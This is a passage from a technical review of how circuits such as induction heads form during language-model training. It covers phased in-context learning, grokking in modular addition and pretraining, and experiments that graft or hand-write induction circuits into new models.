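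OLMo-2-7B trained on about 4.2 million tokens per update, so the jump comes after roughly 210 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues' models had their single phase change after a few billion tokens, so the first appearance of induction heads is unlikely to explain the jump. Literal copying also wouldn't solve the task, because an induction head that matched the marker Y would copy the first word of an earlier translation, which is usually wrong.

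In the best control, Daniels and colleagues changed only the markers, replacing X and Y with "Spanish" and "English", and first-token accuracy rose enough to close the whole gap. So before the jump, the model could already begin a translation, but it couldn't infer from two examples that X and Y called for one. The result also counts against two simpler explanations, that first words are harder to translate or that a sentence can begin in several acceptable ways, since both would apply equally with the meaningful markers.

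In another control, the final marker was Z, which had not appeared in the prompt. Second-token accuracy hardly changed, while first-token accuracy varied widely between checkpoints. Daniels and colleagues take the stable second-token accuracy as a further match with the toy model. The match is only partial, because a new label eventually disrupted the toy model's later predictions.

### Other explanations for the gap

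The test shows a similar pattern of behaviour in OLMo, but not that OLMo has two separate circuits, since the researchers did not examine its attention heads or prune its connections. The second token may also be easy because, once the model has an English word, it can often predict the next one from its general knowledge of English without translating, which it could not do in the toy task. Replacing the third Spanish sentence with an unrelated one would show how much of the second-token accuracy comes from such predictions.

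Accuracy could exaggerate how sudden the change is. The toy experiments used squared error, which records small improvements, but accuracy counts each token only as correct or incorrect. If the probability of the correct first token rose slowly and that token became the most probable at about the same time in many prompts, accuracy would jump. Measuring that probability at each checkpoint would show whether this happened.

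The gap might also come from a single task-recognition mechanism that improves late in training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. In 12 language models, removing these heads reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples much more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around update 1,000 and function-vector heads at around 16,000, and many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. Function-vector heads could explain why the first token lags, because the model needs to recognise the task before it can begin the answer. They explain the jump less well, because their scores rose gradually until the end of training.

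There may also be more than two mechanisms. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models label sentences with arbitrary words after seeing some examples. In OLMo-2 checkpoints, the ability to copy a repeated label appeared first, followed by a tendency to take no information from the examples when no label had repeated, and then the ability to match a new sentence to examples of the same class. Their task is not translation, but it also relies on markers whose meaning the model must infer from the prompt.

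### Three phases where copying shows one

A different toy task produces several phases even though the network is scored on only one token. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network with one attention head per layer, followed by an MLP. The data contain 64 classes of item, 32 labels, and three rules for assigning labels to classes. Each sequence shows four items labelled by one of the rules, then a fifth item for the network to label. The network has to infer the rule from the examples and remember which label that rule gives the fifth item. It can't simply copy a label from the examples, because the fifth item need not match any of them. Minegishi and colleagues call this in-context meta-learning.

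Accuracy rose in three steps. At first the network did not use the examples and picked one of the labels it had memorised for the last item, which gave 30 to 40 per cent. It then attended to the labels in the examples, but not to the items they belonged to, and accuracy rose to about 75 per cent. Finally, the first layer joined each label to its item, as a previous-token head does, the second layer read the joined pairs, and accuracy reached 100 per cent. The attention patterns changed at the same points in training as the accuracy.

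Labels alone help because they can rule out an answer. Suppose there are only two rules, each label belongs to one class, and no class has the same label under both rules. If the last item would be "red" under one rule and "blue" under the other, and "red" appears next to a different item, the answer must be "blue". With $K$ classes and four examples from different classes, this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$. Otherwise the network has to guess, so its accuracy is

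$$\frac{4}{K-1} + \frac12\left(1-\frac{4}{K-1}\right) = \frac12 + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

This gives 79 per cent with 8 classes but only 56 per cent with 32. Networks restricted to this strategy matched the formula closely. The formula doesn't apply to the main experiment, where classes share labels and the mix of labels probably gives more information about the rule.

The researchers also trained networks that could use the attention pattern of only one phase. Networks limited to the first or second pattern stopped improving at that phase's accuracy, while the network limited to the third went straight to 100 per cent. The final circuit can therefore form without the earlier ones. The full network presumably passes through them because they are quicker to learn and already reduce the loss.

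Minegishi and colleagues checked a pretrained language model, GPT2-XL, by having it classify film reviews as positive or negative, with two labelled examples in each prompt. Attention from each label to its review peaked in the early layers, and attention from the end of the prompt to the labels was higher in the middle and later layers. This agrees with the layout of the toy network's final circuit. But the researchers examined only the finished model and averaged over all the heads in each layer, so the check can't show whether GPT2-XL went through the same phases or whether these attention patterns produce its answers.

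### How the task sets the number of phases

Small changes to the task or the network were enough to remove phases:

| Change | Effect on the accuracy curve |
|---|---|
| One rule, with the last item's match always among the examples | One jump, as an induction circuit forms |
| 32 classes instead of 64 | The first phase disappears |
| 128 or 256 classes | The second phase disappears |
| More variation between items of the same class | The second phase disappears, and with enough variation the first does too |
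| 16 or more examples instead of 4 | One jump to 100 per cent |
| Two or more heads per layer | A smooth rise |

A partial strategy produces a visible phase only if the network learns it before a better one and its score differs noticeably from those of the strategies before and after it. The first row is the ordinary copying task, which has no partial strategy between guessing and copying. With many classes, the formula shows that using labels alone is barely better than guessing, so the second phase blends into the first. When items vary a lot within a class, memorising their labels is hard, and the network goes directly to using the examples. Extra examples provide more evidence about the rule here, so they have the opposite effect from the extra pairs in Muşat and colleagues' task, which were distractors.

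The number of phases a researcher sees also depends on which predictions they plot. Daniels and colleagues saw the late drop because they separately plotted predictions of the first vector after each label. An average over all predictions could easily hide the drop, since these make up only a few per cent of them.

A toy model is therefore a poor guide to how many phases a language model will go through, because text contains many tasks with different partial strategies. It can still predict, as in the translation test, which tokens a language model can get right before it recognises the task. The smooth curve in the last row of the table is also misleading. In a network with two heads, one kept relying on memorised labels while the other moved towards the full circuit. At around 30,000 updates, this second head was still attending only to labels, a stage visible in its attention pattern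 but not in the network's accuracy.

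## Delayed generalization in modular arithmetic and in language models

A circuit can also be nearly complete before accuracy rises. The best-known examples come from *grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples early, keeps failing on new examples of the same task for a long time, and then learns to solve those too. Alethea Power and others reported it in 2022 in small transformers trained on arithmetic puzzles. Language models make gradual internal progress before some scores rise, but there is little evidence that they go through grokking's long delay or the removal of memorised answers that ends it.

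### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm behind one case of grokking. Their task was addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 100 plus 20 gives 7. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,800 examples. Each update used all of these examples, so it was also an epoch, a full pass through the training data. They also applied weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update.

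Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent. Accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

The finished network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, which mark a point on a circle, and does the same for $b$. The attention heads and the MLP add the two angles, $\theta = w_k a$ and $\phi = w_k b$, using identities such as

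$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\phi - \sin\theta\,\sin\phi$$

and the output layer gives each possible answer $c$ a score close to

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are constants. Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum at the correct answer. A single frequency would leave near ties, since with $k = 14$ an answer that is wrong by 8 still has a cosine of 0.998. With $k = 35$ the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.990, so using both frequencies rules it out. The main network used five.

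This formula explains 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Deleting the five frequencies from the scores made the network do worse than chance, while deleting everything else cut its loss by 70 per cent.

### Three stages behind one jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was in place at earlier points in training. Their *restricted loss* is computed using only the five key frequencies in the output, so it falls as the general circuit improves. Their *excluded loss* is computed on the training examples with those frequencies removed. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies and should mostly survive the removal, so the excluded loss rises when the network starts to rely on the general circuit instead of memorisation.

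| Stage | Epochs | Training and test loss | Internal measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall, weights shrink |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling, weights shrink sharply |

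The circuit therefore grows for about 8,000 epochs before the jump. During this time the network gradually replaces recalled answers with computed ones, but the memorised part still adds noise to its answers on new pairs. Once the general circuit works well, the memorised part contributes little, and weight decay removes it. The restricted loss is still falling when the jump begins, so the circuit isn't quite finished at that point.

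In the three-factor equation for induction heads, a plateau occurs because the growth of each part of the circuit depends on the others. Here the test loss also stays high because a competing solution hides the effect of a circuit that already partly works. Both causes can operate at once, and the loss curve alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

We also can't predict from the stages when the jump will come. All five networks, trained with different seeds, had memorised their examples by about epoch 1,400, but the later stages ended at different times. The networks also settled on different frequencies, so the researchers had to wait for each network to finish before they knew which frequencies to track. Barez and colleagues describe this as typical of progress measures. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that checks all 56 possible frequencies, but it still requires knowing what kind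 of algorithm to look for.

### The delay depends on repeated data

Grokking occurred only within a range of dataset sizes. With 10 or 20 per cent of the pairs, the network still hadn't generalised after 40,000 epochs. With 30 to 50 per cent it grokked, and did so sooner with more data. With 60 per cent or more it generalised without delay. Grokking did not occur with a modulus of 401. Networks trained on 5 or 10 per cent of those pairs never generalised, and those trained on 20 or 30 per cent did so immediately.

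A likely reason is that memorising more examples requires larger weights, while the general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Weight decay favours whichever solution achieves a given loss with smaller weights, so it favours the rule once there are enough examples. Barez and colleagues report that this account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on a much smaller dataset.

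Nanda and colleagues also tried the task most relevant here. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer to predict the repeated part of a random sequence, which requires an induction circuit. With new sequences at every update, the loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed, but training and test loss fell together. With only 512 sequences, used over and over, the network memorised them first and generalised much later. Five-digit addition and a simple retrieval task gave the same contrast. A sudden drop therefore doesn't require repeated examples, but the gap between seen and unseen examples does. (Repeating whole training examples is different from repeating tokens within a sequence, which made attention emerge sooner in Zucchet and colleagues' tasks.)

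The role of weight decay is less clear. The modular addition network did not grok without regularisation. Dropout could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) lists three studies that found weight decay necessary and eight that did not. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives grokking without weight decay in a model simple enough to solve. Other proposed causes include rounding errors that stop the network from learning once it assigns very high probability to its answers on the training data.

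### The same reasoning path without the wait

More varied training can also remove the delay on a task slightly closer to language. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on artificial facts equivalent to "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The task was to combine two such facts to answer questions like "When was Barack's wife born?" Training included all 40,000 single facts, but 2,000 of them never appeared in a combined question. The test used combined questions about those 2,000 facts.

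The model had fitted its training questions after about 100,000 updates. Over the next 200,000, its middle layers began to represent the right intermediate person (Michelle, in the example) on test questions too. Its answers to the test questions became reliable only after a million updates, so here again part of the solution was in place well before it was visible in the score.

The researchers then added training questions that used each of the 2,000 facts, sometimes as the first step and sometimes as the second. The model now solved the test questions within 300,000 updates, through the same intermediate step. He and colleagues conclude that grokking doesn't create a new way of reasoning. In their view, the path already exists for well-practised facts, and the long wait is the time it takes to connect the remaining facts to it. They judged the paths to be the same by decoding the intermediate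 person from the model's activations, so the test could miss some differences.

When they added only questions that used the facts in the second position, accuracy still rose late, as in grokking, but the right person no longer appeared in the middle layers. A learning curve can look like grokking even when the expected circuit has not formed. The researchers also taught both kinds of model 2,000 new facts. Models with the expected circuit could often use a new fact as the first step of a combined question, though not as the second. Models without it, which were "fake grokked", memorised the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones.

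These results all come from transformers that reuse the same weights in successive layers. Standard transformers have trouble with this task even after very long training, and He and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to them.

### Why pretraining is different

If language models grokked as the arithmetic network does, a skill would develop internally while the model's score on it stayed flat. The model would fit the relevant training text long before it could handle new cases, and it would eventually discard what it had memorised. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects grokking to the shortage of high-quality human text, because grokking suggests a model might move from memorising to understanding by training longer on the same data.

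The arithmetic network had trained on each example about 10,000 times when its test accuracy rose, whereas a language model trains on most of its text once or a few times. On a single pass, the model computes the loss on each batch before learning from it, so the training loss measures performance on unseen text. A gap between training and test performance like the one in grokking could open only for material that the model trains on repeatedly, such as duplicated documents or very common phrases.

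Text also has no single rule that could replace everything a model memorises. A model can't derive a person's date of birth from grammar, so at least some memorised material stays useful. And because many skills share the same weights, a cleanup of one skill would barely change the total size of the weights.

Existing studies are of little help with these differences. Bertolotti and Cazzola's survey lists 19 studies of modular addition, but its only text tasks are film reviews and the kind of artificial facts that He and colleagues used. Longer training on scarce text might still help, but the toy results are a weak reason to expect it, because they show that too little data can prevent generalisation altogether and that adding data usually makes it happen sooner.

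### A test in a 7-billion-parameter model

The largest test so far uses OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied ten checkpoints from the model's pretraining, which made little more than one pass through the data. They took 10,000 training samples each from maths, code, common sense and organic chemistry. They counted a sample as memorised once its loss had fallen below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. They then compared when the model memorised samples with when it began to answer related benchmark questions reliably.

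Li and colleagues found no moment at which the whole model grokked. The model memorised different groups of samples at different times, and the related benchmark scores rose later. They call this local grokking. Maths and code scores improved only after the model had memorised many more samples than it needed in the other two domains. The delay between memorisation and improvement was also longer for groups that the model memorised later.

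To look for internal changes during the delay, they recorded which experts handled each sample in every layer. They compared these routes by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one into another. After memorisation, the routes of samples from the same domain became more alike, mainly in the early layers, but less alike in the final layer. Maths routes did not converge with code routes, which suggests that the change is specific to related material rather than part of a general shift in routing.

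Edit distance correlated with benchmark accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98, far more strongly and consistently than training loss did. But the correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly. The researchers also didn't alter the routes to see whether accuracy would change. Edit distance may be useful for monitoring training, but unlike the restricted loss, it doesn't identify a circuit.

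### Doubts about whether this is grokking

In their robustness tests, Li and colleagues used loss thresholds between 1.5 and 2.0 to decide whether a sample had been memorised. At a loss of 2.0, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 per cent, and at 1.5 about 22 per cent. The arithmetic network, by contrast, was practically certain of its memorised answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a sample may level off before the model has ever seen it, and that earlier studies might have called this generalisation. The delay they measured could therefore be between two kinds of generalisation, first predicting similar text and later answering benchmark questions.

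They also grouped benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model's answers stayed correct. Each group's accuracy therefore has to jump at that checkpoint, which may make the improvement look more sudden than it is. The length of the delay is more informative, but it depends on their choice to pair training samples with questions by textual similarity.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise two further objections. First, Li and colleagues fine-tuned every checkpoint before running the benchmarks, so it is unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern. Li and colleagues had repeated the common-sense analysis with a larger fine-tuning module and found nearly the same correlations, which makes the exact fine-tuning settings less of a concern but doesn't show what the checkpoints could do without fine-tuning.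 Second, they defined memorisation by training loss, without held-out examples for comparison.

An earlier study by Ang Lv and others also lacks a held-out set. They trained a model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens and described the emergence of copying as grokking. But a sudden start to copying isn't enough to show grokking, because induction heads can appear suddenly in training on fresh data, with no gap in performance between seen and unseen examples.

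### Grammar in seen and unseen phrases

Muckatira and colleagues tried to restore the comparison between seen and unseen examples. They trained language models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 updates and tested them on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. For each pair, they identified the shortest phrase that contains both the difference and the context needed to judge it, and counted the pair as seen if either version of that phrase appeared word for word in the training text.

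Six types of grammar passed the researchers' filters. In five of them, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80 per cent accuracy on seen phrases before unseen ones, and the delay was longer than random splits of the same sizes would explain. The sixth showed no delay, and the researchers left it out of the main analysis. Models of the two other sizes also generally reached 80 per cent on seen phrases first.

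This is better evidence that exposure matters, but the delay is much milder than in grokking. Both groups improved within the same short stretch of early training, and at no point was the model nearly perfect on seen phrases while failing on the rest. Phrases that occur in ordinary web text may also be easier because their words are more common, which a random split doesn't control for. And a phrase counted as seen even if it first appeared after the model had learned to judge it correctly.

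### Which findings have appeared in language models

The best-supported prediction is that a circuit grows gradually before performance improves. In Hoogland and colleagues' small language model, the heads that would form the induction circuit began to connect before their attention patterns changed measurably. That model was trained on ordinary text, so hidden progress doesn't depend on the conditions that produce grokking. But nobody appears to have tracked a fully understood algorithm through the pretraining of a large model, as Nanda and colleagues did in a small one. They note that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to the task they studied.

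The long delay seen in modular arithmetic remains doubtful in language models. The studies of OLMoE and of grammar both found that some abilities arrive later than others, but neither found a model that had fitted one set of examples almost perfectly and still failed on new examples of the same kind. A direct test would mix examples of an artificial rule into ordinary pretraining text and vary only how often each example repeats. If the arithmetic results also hold for language models, the model should show no gap when the examples are always new, and a long delay when it sees a small set thousands of times.

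Cleanup has not been tested in language models. Muckatira and colleagues found that the representation of grammar spread over more directions after the model generalised. The arithmetic network became sparser, but the two measurements are too different to compare. Researchers could look for cleanup in the same experiment by disabling the general circuit at successive checkpoints and checking whether the model still recalls the repeated examples. The model might keep recalling them indefinitely. In one of Musat and colleagues' copying networks, a memorised route survived intact to the end of training, even though the rest of the network usually overrode it.

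## Placing a ready-made induction circuit in a new language model

Singh and colleagues clamped finished parts of an induction circuit in their image-and-label transformer, and the remaining parts formed sooner. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) copied a trained circuit into a new language model, but left all the weights free to change as the model trained on English text. They also tried writing a circuit directly into the weights. Both versions gave the new model a large head start, but the trained model that supplied the circuit had almost no advantage left after longer training.

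### What pre-pretraining passes on

The copied circuit came from pre-pretraining, a short phase of training on a different, often artificial corpus before ordinary pretraining. Hu, Petty and colleagues used an artificial language called Shuffle Dyck in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025). Every opening bracket in this language must eventually be closed, but brackets of different types may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". After this phase, a one-billion-parameter model needed 33 per cent fewer tokens to reach the loss of a model trained on web text alone.

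Fittschen and colleagues used a model with 127 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They pre-pretrained "donor" models on 1 million to 100 million words of English, German or Turkish web text, on English with each word replaced by its part of speech, or on Shuffle Dyck. They then discarded each donor's tokenizer, embeddings and output layer, restarted the optimiser, and trained the model on English text that was not in any donor's training data. They kept only the weights of the 12 layers, so what a donor had learned about particular tokens could not transfer directly.

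The baseline was the same model without a donor. The researchers ran every configuration with three seeds, which changed the initial weights, the data order and the tokenizer. They tuned the learning rates for the baseline, which may have put the models with a donor at a disadvantage.

### A head start that fades

The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the loss, for donors pre-pretrained on 100 million words. Perplexities are comparable only within a row, because the tokenizer changes with the amount of training text.

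| Words of English after the reset | No donor | English donor | Shuffle Dyck donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 250.4 | 137.5 (45% lower) | 242.6 (3% lower) |
| 30 million | 90.2 | 70.9 (21% lower) | 82.9 (8% lower) |
| 100 million | 46.6 | 45.3 (3% lower) | 44.9 (4% lower) |
| 300 million | 33.2 | 32.9 (1% lower) | 32.2 (3% lower) |

Most of the early gain did not depend on the donor having learned English. After 10 million words of training, the best German and Turkish donors lowered perplexity by 35 and 37 per cent, and the best part-of-speech donor lowered it by 20 per cent. But a donor pre-pretrained on only 1 million words of English raised perplexity by about a quarter after 10 million and 30 million words, and Fittschen and colleagues don't know why.

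Within a single run of 100 million words, the English donor's advantage peaked at about 30 per cent, while only the model with a donor had induction heads. It narrowed as the baseline formed its own, between about 15 million and 30 million words, or roughly 21 to 42 million tokens. Aoyama and colleagues' law predicts that induction heads form at about 39 million tokens for this batch size and context length, so an unusually slow baseline did not exaggerate the head start.

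Even 300 million words is a short training run, at about three tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 or more that language models usually train on. But an advantage that has shrunk to 1 per cent this early is unlikely to matter much to the final loss of a longer run.

### The circuit stays in the same heads

The researchers used the usual test on repeated random tokens to find the circuit. They counted a head as an induction head if it gave more than 0.3 of its attention on average to the correct next token in the earlier copy, and as a previous-token head if it gave more than 0.5 to the token just before the current one.

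The English donor's circuit had two previous-token heads, in layers 1 and 4, and four induction heads, in layers 4, 5, 7 and 8, counting the first layer as 0. The previous-token heads supply the induction heads' keys. When the researchers removed both, the score of the induction head in layer 5 fell from 0.70 to 0.01.

They then trained the same English donor with three different seeds after the reset. Only four induction heads passed the threshold in at least one run, and three of them passed in every run. Those three had already been induction heads in the donor. Both of the donor's previous-token heads also survived, though individual runs added others.

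Without a donor, three runs that started from the same random layers formed 12 induction heads in total, and no two runs had one in common. In Singh and colleagues' small transformer, changing the data order had little effect on which heads emerged first. Here the seeds changed the embeddings and the tokenizer as well as the data order, so it's unclear which change made the heads form in different places.

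### What the graft must include

Correlated timing and shared positions don't prove that the circuit causes the gain, so Fittschen and colleagues copied, or grafted, selected components of the English donor into an otherwise random model and trained it on 30 million words. They also did the reverse, giving the same components of the full donor new random weights before training. The table shows how much of the full donor's gain remained in each case.

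| Components | Grafted into a random model | Randomised in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 14% | 30% |
| Layer 0 and the two previous-token heads | 64% | 28% |
| Layer 0 and the four induction heads | 39% | 14% |
| Layer 0 and all six heads | 79% | 6% |
| Layer 0 and six randomly chosen donor heads | 37% | 28% |
| The six circuit heads without layer 0 | 15% | 59% |
| Six randomly chosen donor heads without layer 0 | −12% | 97% |

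With layer 0 in place, the circuit heads added 65 percentage points, compared with 23 for randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The benefit therefore depends on which trained heads are used.

The graft that recovered about 80 per cent of the gain contains 9.7 million parameters, or 7.7 per cent of the model, which is more than a reader would expect from the description "two previous-token heads and four induction heads". Nearly nine-tenths of those parameters are in layer 0.

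Layer 0 matters because its MLP adds nearly the same vector at every position. The previous-token heads need this constant to attend by position regardless of which tokens are there. When the researchers removed the MLP's output from the donor, the score of the previous-token head in layer 1 fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but when they replaced the output with its average, the score was 1.00. The attention heads in layer 0 also contribute by copying each token's identity into a form that later heads can use.

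The last column can make an essential part of the circuit look unimportant, because the model can relearn what the researchers randomised at the start of training. Randomising only the six circuit heads left 59 per cent of the gain, probably because the model could rebuild them quickly with a trained layer 0 in place.

The partial grafts come closest to the toy experiments because they leave some of the circuit to be learned. Supplying layer 0 and the previous-token heads gave most of the benefit, while supplying layer 0 and the induction heads gave hardly more than layer 0 with random heads. This differs from the three-factor equation, in which the parts are interchangeable. Previous-token heads may help more because they are also useful for predicting common phrases, whereas induction heads have little to match without previous-token heads. The results are in perplexity, so they don't show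 how much sooner the missing heads formed.

Moving the previous-token heads and induction heads together also avoids much of the routing problem that Singh and colleagues had when they transplanted a first layer between seeds, because the induction heads already read from the directions the previous-token heads write to.

### A circuit written by hand

Grafted weights could still contain hidden knowledge of language. To rule this out, Fittschen and colleagues built the circuit themselves in a random model, without copying any weights:

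1. Three heads in layer 0 copy the identity of the current token into a fixed part of the residual stream.
2. The MLP in layer 0 writes the constant vector.
3. Two previous-token heads use the constant to attend one position back, and copy that token's identity into another part of the stream.
4. Four induction heads use these copied identities as their keys.

The third step relies on rotary position embeddings, which divide each query and key into 32 pairs of numbers and rotate every pair as the position changes, some faster than others. If the query and key are otherwise the same at every position, the attention score depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between them:

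$$\ell(\Delta)=\sum_{p=1}^{32}A_p\cos(\theta_p\Delta-\varphi_p)$$

Here $\theta_p$ is the angle pair $p$ rotates per position, and the weights determine the pair's strength $A_p$ and starting angle $\varphi_p$. Setting $\varphi_p=\theta_p$ for the eight fastest pairs makes their cosines all peak at a distance of 1. The 12 slowest pairs hardly rotate over short distances, so the researchers used them to subtract a nearly constant amount, equal to the fast pairs' score at a distance of 2. The total is then positive for the previous token, zero for the one before it and negative further back. The two heads scored 0.97 and 0.99 on the previous-token test, but only 0.68 without the subtraction.

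Before any training, the four hand-written induction heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81. After training on 30 million words, the model's median perplexity was 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for the baseline. This is 102 per cent of the donor's gain over the baseline, but the difference between the model and the donor is within the variation between seeds. The induction heads ended up where the researchers had placed them.

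This is strong evidence that the early gain comes from what the circuit does and not from knowledge of language. A change in scale doesn't explain the gain either, because the added weights were of ordinary size for a random start. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) suggested that a formula for the initial weights might one day replace training on artificial data, and for this one circuit it can. But Fittschen and colleagues took the positions of the heads and several other settings from a trained donor, so they did not design the circuit from theory alone.

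The toy prediction holds for early training, since a model that starts with an induction circuit improves sooner. The evidence that the circuit makes little difference by the end of training is less direct, because the researchers tested the grafted and hand-written circuits only at 30 million words. The 1 per cent difference at 300 million words comes from the full donor. The advantage of the grafted circuits would probably fade in the same way, because the baseline soon learns what they supply. Training the hand-written model for longer would test this.

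### Other benefits that fade or last

Some benefits of pre-pretraining disappear when the baseline model is better initialised. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, reported up to 6 per cent better language modelling after training on grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced a 5.4 per cent gain in a model with 400 million parameters. But when they started the embeddings at smaller values, the baseline improved by 9 per cent and the gain vanished. In a separate experiment with tuned starting weights, pre-pretraining helped at 50 million and 100 million tokens of text but not at 1 billion. Fittschen and colleagues' head start might also shrink against such a baseline.

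Results also depend on the random seed. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, trained models on bracket languages before training them on six European languages. In many settings, the first stage helped with some seeds and hurt with others, although the smallest models improved fairly consistently on English.

Stern and colleagues also found that models quickly get worse at the pre-pretraining data once ordinary training begins, and they suggest that the model overwrites what it learned. But the inherited induction heads show that a circuit can stay in place and remain useful even when the model can no longer handle the data that produced it, so performance on that data doesn't fully measure what the model has kept.

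The benefits sometimes last longer in larger models. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, some on up to 100 billion tokens. At 3 billion parameters, first training on Shuffle Dyck saved at least 21 billion tokens of ordinary training. An equally long first phase on ordinary text gave almost no benefit, as we'd expect if the main early contribution of that phase were an induction circuit that the baseline had long since formed. Only tasks that improved long-range retrieval raised benchmark scores. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports a similar saving from formal logical derivations: models reached 80 per cent accuracy on linguistic tasks after 36 billion fewer tokens.

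These studies measured performance on benchmarks, whereas Stern and colleagues relied mainly on loss, and the two can diverge. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained small models to track items added to and removed from a stack. The models' final loss on ordinary text was about the same as without this phase. But after fine-tuning, they scored up to 3.9 points higher out of 100 on questions that require several dependent steps. In the smaller model, this advantage persisted through billions of tokens of text. Fittschen and colleagues measured only perplexity, so they could have missed lasting effects of an early induction circuit on particular skills.

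Results with the Shuffle Dyck donor suggest a different kind of benefit. The donor had no induction heads, and models that started from it formed them no earlier than the baseline. Yet after 300 million words, these models were still 3 per cent ahead of the baseline and had overtaken those started from the English donor in every seed. The result at that length rests on a single donor, and nobody has identified what it passed on.

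## Which heads make up the induction circuit in billion-parameter models

The induction heads that Fittschen and colleagues placed in a new model mostly stayed in the same positions, but their training runs covered at most a few hundred million words. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed attention heads over much longer runs, of 300 billion to 5 trillion tokens, in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The first two are ordinary dense transformers, while OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model from the study of local grokking, uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. Induction heads appeared early in all three models, as small models would suggest. But of all the heads in either the early or the final set, only about a third were in both.

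### Finding heads by where they attend

Xu tested eight to ten public checkpoints of each model on 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. In each sequence, the pair A B appears once and A appears again later. An induction head should attend from the second A to B. Xu measures this by selectivity, the attention to B divided by the average attention to other positions. If a head gives B a share $a$ of its attention,

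$$\text{selectivity} \approx \frac{255\,a}{1-a}$$

so the threshold of 50 for an induction head means about 16 per cent of the head's attention. Similar ratios identify previous-token heads, duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its earlier occurrence, and attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token in the sequence.

Xu chose the threshold of 50 using a smaller model, Pythia 410M, where removing all 11 heads above it reduced copying accuracy to zero. A companion paper, Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), tested the threshold on the three larger models. Removing the heads above 50 eliminated 94 to 100 per cent of copying accuracy, so most of the heads that matter for this test are above the threshold.

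The test itself is less satisfactory, since the correct token was the top prediction in only 1 to 5 per cent of sequences at the end of training. This may be because one repeated token among some 250 random ones is weak evidence that more repetition will follow. The controls, in which Xu removed random heads from the same layers, also varied a lot. In Pythia 1B, one random removal raised accuracy from 4 to 36 per cent, while accuracy averaged 8 per cent after eight others. Xu therefore used several random removals as controls in the later experiments. There is also some evidence from natural text, where removing OLMoE's four final induction heads reduced accuracy on repeated tokens 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did.

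### An early circuit with different members

At least three induction heads had passed the threshold by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia (2.1 per cent of training), 23 billion in OLMo (0.8 per cent) and 20 billion in OLMoE (0.4 per cent).

These figures are upper limits on when the heads formed. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, well after the phase change in Olsson and colleagues' models, and five heads had already passed the threshold by then. The main analysis of Pythia has no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, but a separate check of the threshold included one at 2.1 billion, where the strongest head already had a selectivity of 125. Pythia's first induction heads therefore probably formed before 2.1 billion tokens, which is closer to the roughly 0.8 billion that Aoyama and colleagues' law gives for the start of the heads' rise.

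Xu also found signs of change before the heads passed the threshold. The participation ratio measures roughly how many directions a head's output varies in across the test sequences:

$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

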